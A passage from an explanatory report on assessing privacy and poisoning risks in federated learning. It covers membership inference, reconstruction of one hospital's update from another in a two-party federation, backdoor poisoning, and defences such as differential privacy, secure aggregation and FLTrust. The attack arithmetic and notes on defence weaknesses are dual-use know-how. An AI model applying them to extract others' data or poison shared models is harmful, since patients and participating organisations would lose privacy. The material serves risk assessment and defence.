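The legal definition may still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would have stated that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person with means it is reasonably likely to use, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The member states announced their position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They kept the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize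 negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. At that point the European Parliament had not agreed on a position, so final negotiations could not begin. Assessors should use the current definition for now.

### The Swedish heart-failure pilot

A Swedish pilot shows how much can depend on such an assessment. Valadi and colleagues describe how two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) reviewed the project and concluded that the weights of each provider's local model might contain sensitive information. It considered an attack difficult but thought one provider might be able to reconstruct private information from the other. The project was not extended.

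The concern is reasonable for a federation of two, because averaging hides very little. Suppose one hospital has 100 records and returns 0.90 for a parameter, the other has 300 records, and the average is 0.675. The first hospital can calculate what the second one returned:

$$\frac{400 \times 0.675 - 100 \times 0.90}{300} = 0.60$$

It can do the same for every other parameter, so it sees the other hospital's local model as clearly as the server does. It also has many records of similar patients, which would be expensive for an outsider to obtain.

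But even if an attack is possible, whether a project should stop depends on how much one provider could learn about the other's patients, and how much of that it could have guessed from its own patients. The providers could have measured both by attacking models trained on data from patients who had agreed to take part in a test. The result might have justified ending the project, or continuing it with more participants or stronger protection.

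Valadi and colleagues tested images, but the pilot used tables of patient data, so their experiments don't answer the question for this pilot. Five of the seven researchers work at Scaleout Systems, a company that sells federated-learning software, so they have an interest in the technology's adoption. They report that Swedish authorities have since become more favourable to federated learning, provided organisations assess the specific risks.

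### Mistakes a reviewer can spot

A reviewer can find many of the common mistakes in an assessment without repeating any experiments:

- It covers only one data level. A success rate of 20% with 500 records doesn't reveal whether 50 would do as well or 5,000 would do much better.
- The attacker's data is a random split of the dataset used for training. This gives the attacker a perfect match, which few real attackers have. Jebreel and colleagues add that researchers often reserve half of the data for shadow models, which leaves the target with less training data and makes it overfit. Such a test is useful as a worst case but not as an estimate for an attacker with public records.
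- An inference attack has no model-free baseline, or the baseline is worse than simple guessing.
- The precision comes from a test in which half the candidates are members. For one attack in Jebreel and colleagues' review, precision was 98.65% in such a test but 89.02% with 10% members. By the same formula, it would be about 42% with 1%.
- The assessor tested only the final model, although the attacker can see individual updates.
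- The attack failed, and nobody checked that it works on a system known to leak.
- The cost estimate leaves out labelling, or charges the full price of reusable data to a single system.

Omitting a review date is the mistake that takes longest to show. The EDPB recommends periodic reassessment because identification typically becomes more likely as techniques improve and more data becomes available. In the invented federation, one leak of 500 records turned the attacker's $5,000 loss into a $3,000 profit. An assessment should therefore have an expiry date and a list of events that require an earlier review, such as a breach at a similar hospital, a new public dataset, a stronger attack or a change in the federation's members. The review should cover updates from earlier rounds, because an attacker who saved them can try again when better data appears.

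## Choosing defences that hold if the attacker obtains more data

A leak of matching records can quickly make an assessment out of date, so an assessor should ask whether each defence would still work if the attacker obtained 10,000 matched records. Differential privacy would, because its guarantee covers every possible attacker. Secure aggregation would still hide individual updates, and checks on who may join would still keep out fake clients. Many other defences have only been shown to stop known attacks and may fail against an attacker with better data.

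A typical example is altering updates until known attacks fail. A client can set the smallest numbers in its update to zero, or add noise without calculating a formal guarantee. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) proposes adding noise only at right angles to the true gradient, which disturbs training less. It counts a defence as safe if every record that exactly fits the altered update is far from the real one. But an attacker with similar images doesn't need an exact fit, because it can apply the same defence to its own images and train a model to undo it. The inversion model from 2022 was trained this way and undid a defence that kept only the sign of each number.

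### The limit that differential privacy sets

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a hospital trained on Anna's record. Let $D$ be the training data with her record and $D'$ the same data without it. The attacker studies the output of training, such as the final model, and accuses Anna if the output belongs to some set $S$. Auxiliary data, shadow models and computing power only help the attacker choose a better $S$. The chance of a correct accusation is $P(\mathcal{A}(D) \in S)$, and the chance of a false one is $P(\mathcal{A}(D') \in S)$. Putting these into the definition of differential privacy gives

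$$\text{true-positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false-positive rate} + \delta$$

The definition covers every $S$, including the one an attacker with every other training record would choose. *That which we call private* (2019) gives the bound in this form. In *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) proved the converse, that an algorithm is differentially private if no test can beat this limit or a matching limit on missed members.

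Ignoring $\delta$, the bound gives these limits:

| $\varepsilon$ | Most members an attacker can find at a 1% false-positive rate | At a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 5.5% |
| 10 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

At $\varepsilon = 10$ and a 1% false-positive rate, the formula allows a true-positive rate of about 22,000%, which rules out nothing.

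Measured attacks often fail at such values anyway. The winning attack in the NIST exercise did no better than chance at $\varepsilon = 10$. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) simulated four participants training an image classifier. Without protection, a membership attack by one participant was 75% accurate. Noise added by each participant ($\varepsilon = 8.6$) reduced this to 55%, and noise added by the server ($\varepsilon = 5.8$) reduced it to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the privacy guarantee at these values doesn't rule out a much stronger attack, and average accuracy can hide a few badly exposed people.

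A single value of $\varepsilon$ can also understate the protection. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) notes that some algorithms satisfy several pairs of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at once. Suppose a server publishes one number, which any one person can change by at most 2, and adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Then $\varepsilon \approx 10$ at $\delta = 0.00001$. The attacker must distinguish two bell curves that are two standard deviations apart, and even the best test finds only 37% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. An assessor should therefore ask for the whole curve of limits as well as $\varepsilon$.

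The stated $\varepsilon$ must also cover all rounds of training. If each of 50 rounds has $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding them gives a total of 5, although Kairouz and colleagues proved tighter bounds. Naseri and colleagues describe a defence called "weak differential privacy", which ignores earlier rounds when it sets the noise, so its true $\varepsilon$ is very large.

Strong protection can make a model much less accurate. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) compares models trained centrally on ImageNet, a large photo collection. The best ordinary models were about 90% accurate, while one trained entirely with differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 8$ was 39.2% accurate. Developers can reduce this loss by training on public data first and using private data only for fine-tuning, but Cyffers warns that the privacy guarantee for fine-tuning doesn't cover private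 records that also appear in the public data.

### Records, participants and populations

The guarantee can cover single records or everything that one participant holds. Each participant can provide record-level protection by adding noise during its own training, which also protects the records from a dishonest server. For participant-level protection, the server usually limits the length of each update, averages the updates and adds noise. Participants then have to trust the server, because it sees their updates before adding the noise.

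Participant-level protection suits phones because a phone mostly holds one person's data. For hospitals, record-level protection is closer to what patients need, but it is weaker for patients with several records. With $\varepsilon = 1$ per record, a patient with five records is guaranteed only $\varepsilon = 5$, which sets no useful limit on an attacker's true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

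Hiding a whole hospital's contribution usually reduces accuracy too much in a small federation. If each of ten hospitals supplies a tenth of the data, noise that hides one hospital's contribution also hides much of what the model should learn. When Naseri and colleagues simulated ten participants training a gender classifier, participant-level protection at $\varepsilon = 4.7$ left the classifier only 57% accurate.

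Without a formal guarantee, a client's protection can also depend on what other clients do. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *United We Defend*, simulated federations where only some clients used a defence. The defence made the protected clients' training records harder to distinguish from outsiders' records, but easier to distinguish from unprotected clients' records. Their remedy, in which the protected clients coordinate their training and noise, weakened seven attacks with a small loss of accuracy, but it has no formal guarantee either.

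Even a strong differential privacy guarantee doesn't stop an attacker from learning about the population. If a model shows that smokers often get a certain disease, anyone who knows that Anna smokes can infer that she is at risk, whether or not the hospital trained on her record. Suppose that, in the invented federation of six hospitals, the attacker could pick out 4 of the 200 patients even from models trained without their records, because their blood tests are typical of people in treatment. Training on their records with $\varepsilon = 1$ for each patient could raise the expected number to at most about 11, but differential privacy wouldn't reduce the original 4.

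For the same reason, it is a poor defence against an attack that infers properties of a whole dataset. Removing one photo hardly changes the share of photos that show a property, so record-level noise didn't stop this attack in the tests by Naseri and colleagues. Participant-level noise at $\varepsilon = 8.1$ reduced the attack's performance only from 87% to 85%.

### What secure aggregation hides

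Secure aggregation prevents the attacker from seeing individual updates, however much auxiliary data they have. In a simple version, two hospitals agree on a secret random number, such as 5,000. One adds it to its value and the other subtracts it. The server receives 5,090 and −4,820 instead of 90 and 180, but the sum is still 270.

*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) shows how much less a server can learn when it sees only an average of clients' updates. Clients trained the last layer of a model that classifies sketches, and the server had public drawings of every class. From a single client's update, the server recovered all the labels in a batch and produced recognisable sketches, although these looked more like typical examples of each class than the client's own drawings. The server also estimated how many sketches of each class the clients had used. It was 87.5% accurate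 with one client's update, but only 75.0% accurate with the average of five or ten. Assuming that every class was equally common would have given 80.0%, so this attack learned nothing useful from the average. The test didn't include the cryptography that would hide individual updates, and a better attack might learn more from the same average.

The sum protects a client only if enough honest clients contribute to it. In a federation of two, like the Swedish pilot, it doesn't protect either member from the other. A dishonest server that can register fake clients could create the same situation by grouping one real client with only fake ones, so checking who may join also protects privacy. Attacks on the shared model remain possible, and auxiliary data can make them stronger.

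Secure aggregation can also make participant-level protection possible without a trusted server. If each of 100 clients adds a hundredth of the required noise variance, the sum contains the full amount, and the server never sees the weakly protected individual updates. The protection weakens if clients drop out or don't add their share of the noise.

### Checking updates that nobody can see

The same secrecy helps a poisoner. If the smallest hospital in the first example of federated averaging sends −6, the server receives a sum of 0 instead of 690. It can't identify which hospital caused this, and it can't use a median or Multi-Krum, because both compare individual updates.

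Researchers have proposed several ways to combine secrecy with checks:

- Each client attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a hidden value meets a condition without revealing the value. The condition can be that the update is no longer than a set limit. RiseFL is one system that checks updates with such proofs.
- Each client splits its update into two random-looking parts and sends them to different servers. For example, 90 can become 1,000 and −910. ELSA uses two servers and limits the length of updates. Neither server can read an update unless the two collude.
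- The parties run the aggregation inside a secure multi-party computation, which lets them calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. SafeFL takes this approach.

Like ordinary norm bounding, a limit on an update's length still lets an attacker with good data choose a harmful direction. Checking the direction requires more computation on hidden values. Ren and Zhang note that multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, require substantially more communication and computation. They describe secure aggregation as a practical compromise.

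The server may also cheat when it applies the check. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) notes that schemes combining secrecy and robustness rarely address this. Its protocol verifies the server's decisions but assumes that clients submit their updates unencrypted. *PRoVeFL* (2026) proposes a protocol intended to keep updates private, filter out harmful ones and let others verify the server's work.

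### Who may join, and how much each participant can do

An operator can verify participants' identities, check that the software runs on a genuine device, or require a deposit. It can also limit new clients' influence until they have taken part for some time. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) mentions admission, probation and forfeited deposits as parts of an earlier design, but doesn't test them. Operators therefore have to estimate how difficult and expensive it would be for an attacker to pass their checks.

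Even a modest price for fake clients can change what an attacker should buy. In the 2024 simulation by Mozaffari and colleagues, a fake client cost $1. Under norm bounding, spending another $100 on fake clients lowered accuracy by about 20 points, while spending it on data from two more genuine clients lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The two purchases would lower accuracy equally if a fake client cost about $12. At $50 per fake client, spending another $100 on them would lower accuracy by only 0.4 points.

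Keeping the share of malicious clients low can be enough in very large systems. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), a review of 50 defences, includes a simulation based on 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a programming Q&A site. An attack had no effect, even on plain averaging, when the share of malicious clients was as small as a limited budget allows. But admission checks don't stop a dishonest employee of a member hospital or someone who takes over a genuine client.

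Limits on each participant's influence cover these cases too. If no update can be longer than $\tau$, then $m$ malicious updates among $n$ can shift a plain average by at most

$$\frac{m}{n}\,\tau$$

in one round, however good the attacker's data. With $\tau = 0.5$, one client in 1,000 can shift the average by 0.0005, and one hospital in five can shift it by 0.1. A cap on records per client similarly limits data poisoning. However, shifts can build up over many rounds, so this formula doesn't limit the final loss of accuracy.

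Participant-level differential privacy limits an attacker's effect on the finished model. Suppose training without the attacker had a 0.1% chance of producing a model with a particular backdoor. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a negligible $\delta$, adding one malicious participant could raise this to at most 0.27%. With ten malicious participants, the upper bound is $e^{10}$ times the original chance, which exceeds 100%, so the guarantee is useless.

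In their 2020 tests with 2,400 participants and one attacker, Naseri and colleagues found that noise added by the server at $\varepsilon = 3$ reduced a backdoor's success from 88% to 6%. Norm bounding alone reduced it to 37%, and noise added by every client reduced it to 10%. However, an attacker who controls the client software can skip that noise, and the attack sometimes became stronger when only honest clients added it. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) presents attacks that confirm that client-side noise alone is not a reliable defence against poisoning.

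### The defender's own auxiliary data

Defenders can use auxiliary data too. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, gave the server a small, clean dataset for the same task as the clients. In each round, the server trains on this data to produce its own update $g_0$. It then gives each client's update $g_i$ a trust score based on the angle between the two:

$$t_i = \max\big(0, \cos(g_i, g_0)\big), \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sum_i t_i} \sum_i t_i\, \frac{\lVert g_0 \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\, g_i$$

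An update that points in the same direction as the server's scores 1, and one at a right angle or more to it scores 0. The server also rescales every update to the length of its own update. If the server's update $g_0$ is (1, 0), an honest update of (2, 1) scores 0.89, while an update of (−50, 0) scores 0 and has no influence.

In most tests of FLTrust, the trusted dataset had 100 examples, and 20% of clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, the error rate under FLTrust never exceeded 20%, compared with 16% for plain averaging without an attack. The highest error rates for Krum, the trimmed mean and the median were between 72% and 90%. The attacker already knew all clients' data and updates, so records from more clients would not have helped, although a better attack method might have. Increasing the trusted dataset from 100 to 500 examples helped only slightly on handwritten digits.

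The makeup of the trusted data mattered much more. Cao and colleagues drew a growing share of the 100 examples from a single class and measured the error rate on CIFAR-10:

| Share of trusted examples from one class | Error without an attack | Error under an attack designed for FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |

At 60%, the model still appears to work normally when nobody attacks it, but the defence has mostly failed. Operators therefore have to test the model under attack.

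A study from October 2026 found that missing classes matter more than the number of examples. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, tested a related method on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, six of which trained on wrong labels:

| Trusted images | Best accuracy in any round | Accuracy after the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100, all classes | 84.4% | 68.3% |
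| 1,000, all classes | 83.9% | 62.2% |
| 1,500, all classes | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| 1,500, all classes, greyscale | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| 1,500, 5 of 10 classes | 82.8% | 63.6% |
| 1,500, 2 of 10 classes | 16.0% | 10.2% |

With few images, training became unstable in later rounds. An operator could avoid much of the resulting drop in performance by testing the model regularly and keeping the best version, but this requires clean test data.

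Shestakov and colleagues also retested FLTrust, with much worse results than in 2020. Models trained with it were 76.7% accurate without an attack, compared with 91.7% for plain averaging, and accuracy dropped to the level of guessing under three of five attacks. In one of these, malicious clients sent only random numbers, which FLTrust should score close to zero, so the training set-up may explain part of the failure. Perifanis and Pavlidis had better results using 1,000 images left over from earlier central training. With 30% malicious clients, FLTrust reduced a backdoor's success rate from 21.9% to 1.8% without measurably reducing ordinary accuracy. It offered no protection when every client was malicious.

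A trusted dataset can also make the server reject honest clients. *FoggyTrust* (2026) points out that an update may get a low score simply because the client's data differs from the trusted data. The only children's hospital in a federation could lose its influence this way. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't discard such updates completely. In tests with 3,000 trusted examples, the method outperformed FLTrust even when its own trusted data lacked three classes and FLTrust's was representative.

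Collecting 100 labelled examples is often cheap. At the $2 per record assumed earlier, a specialist would charge $200 to label them. Cao and colleagues suggest that a company's employees could create the dataset, and warn that FLTrust may fail if someone poisons that dataset. The server may also have no suitable records for a rare disease.

FLTrust can also weaken privacy. It requires a server that sees individual updates and has a matched, labelled dataset, which many of the privacy attacks described earlier also need. Adding FLTrust to stop poisoning may therefore make a dishonest server more dangerous. *FL-OA* (2026) has a third party check the updates, so the server doesn't have to own the trusted data. This keeps the data from the server only if the server and the third party don't collude, and the trusted data may still differ from the clients' data.

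### Making data scarce

A hospital could also make attacks harder by not publishing a dataset that resembles its training data. The attacker would then have to get similar data elsewhere, which may delay a poisoning attack until training has ended. This doesn't hinder attackers who are participants and already have similar records, and it does little if the attacker can buy records, steal them or use a public generative model instead. Some attacks also need very little auxiliary data. In the 2022 tests of trained inversion, word frequencies were enough to reconstruct much of the text.

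Past attempts to anonymise data show the danger of assuming that attackers can't get other data to link records to people. Cyffers recounts how Latanya Sweeney found that ZIP code, birth date and sex uniquely identified 87.1% of people in the 1990 US census. Sweeney also used other data to pick out the Massachusetts governor's record from health data published without names. Researchers later linked anonymous Netflix viewing histories to public profiles on IMDb, a film website.

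Withholding data is most useful when an attacker must act quickly and has no other source. It is a poor defence for medical records that will remain sensitive for decades. It also makes the risk harder to measure, because assessors need matched data too. An operator should treat withholding data as extra protection, and check that the other defences would be enough if the data leaked.

| Defence | Attacks it addresses | Does it depend on the attacker's data? | Main cost |
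|---|---|---|---|
| Record-level differential privacy | Membership inference and reconstruction of single records | No, but high values of $\varepsilon$ set no useful limit | Accuracy |
| Participant-level differential privacy | Inference about one participant, poisoning by very few participants | No, with the same caveat | Accuracy, especially with few participants; trust in the server unless clients add the noise |
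| Secure aggregation | The server's attacks on individual updates | No for hiding updates; yes for what the sum reveals | Computing and communication; blocks ordinary poisoning checks |
| Secure aggregation with limits on length | The same attacks, plus oversized updates | Partly: better data still improves the direction of harmful updates | More computing, or a second independent server |
| Admission checks | Fake clients | No, but they don't stop compromised clients | Verification, and the loss of some honest participants |
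| Norm bounding and caps on records | Poisoning | Partly, for the same reason as limits on length | Less influence for honest clients with unusual data |
| Multi-Krum | Poisoning | Strongly: one client's data greatly strengthened the attack | Loss of honest updates; the server must see each update |
| FLTrust and related methods | Poisoning | Less than on the quality of the defender's data | Clean, labelled records of every class; the server or an auditor must see each update |
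| Pruning, or noise without a guarantee | Reconstruction, some membership inference | Yes | Some accuracy, and new tests when attacks improve |
| Withholding similar data | Attacks that need matched records | Completely | Less data for research and testing |
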